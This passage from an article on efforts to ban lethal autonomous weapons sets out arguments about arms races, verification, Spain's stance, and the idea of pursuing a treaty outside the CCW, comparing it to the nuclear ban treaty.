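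The other motive is military advantage. Advocacy groups say that Russia, like the United States, wants fewer limits on developing these weapons. Rodríguez replies that an arms race would hurt everyone. He argues that machines would speed up fighting until human operators could no longer control an escalation, and that even if the great powers deterred one another, they would fight through proxies, harming civilians. A government could accept this argument and still refuse to disarm first. He doesn't propose a way to verify a ban. Verification would be difficult because a software update can turn a supervised drone into an autonomous one.

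Evidence on Spain's position is thin and somewhat contradictory. Telos (2025), the magazine of the Fundación Telefónica, lists Spain with Austria, Mexico and Ireland among dozens of states that want a preventive ban. Font told Xarxanet that none of the industrialised countries developing these technologies, including all Western ones, favoured limits. She said this about ten years into the international debate. Spain may have changed its position since, or she may have been generalising. Spain was not one of the seven countries that proposed negotiations before the November conference.

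Font has a clearer idea than Rodríguez of how to get a ban without the great powers' support. In 2017 a majority of states, none of them nuclear-armed, adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons. She hopes that states which only buy military technology could do the same for autonomous weapons through the General Assembly. Løvold also concludes that supporters will have to seek a ban outside the CCW. Such a treaty wouldn't bind Russia or the United States, though it might make the weapons harder to sell and to defend in public. In 2022 Rodríguez still described the CCW as the forum that could produce the ban.
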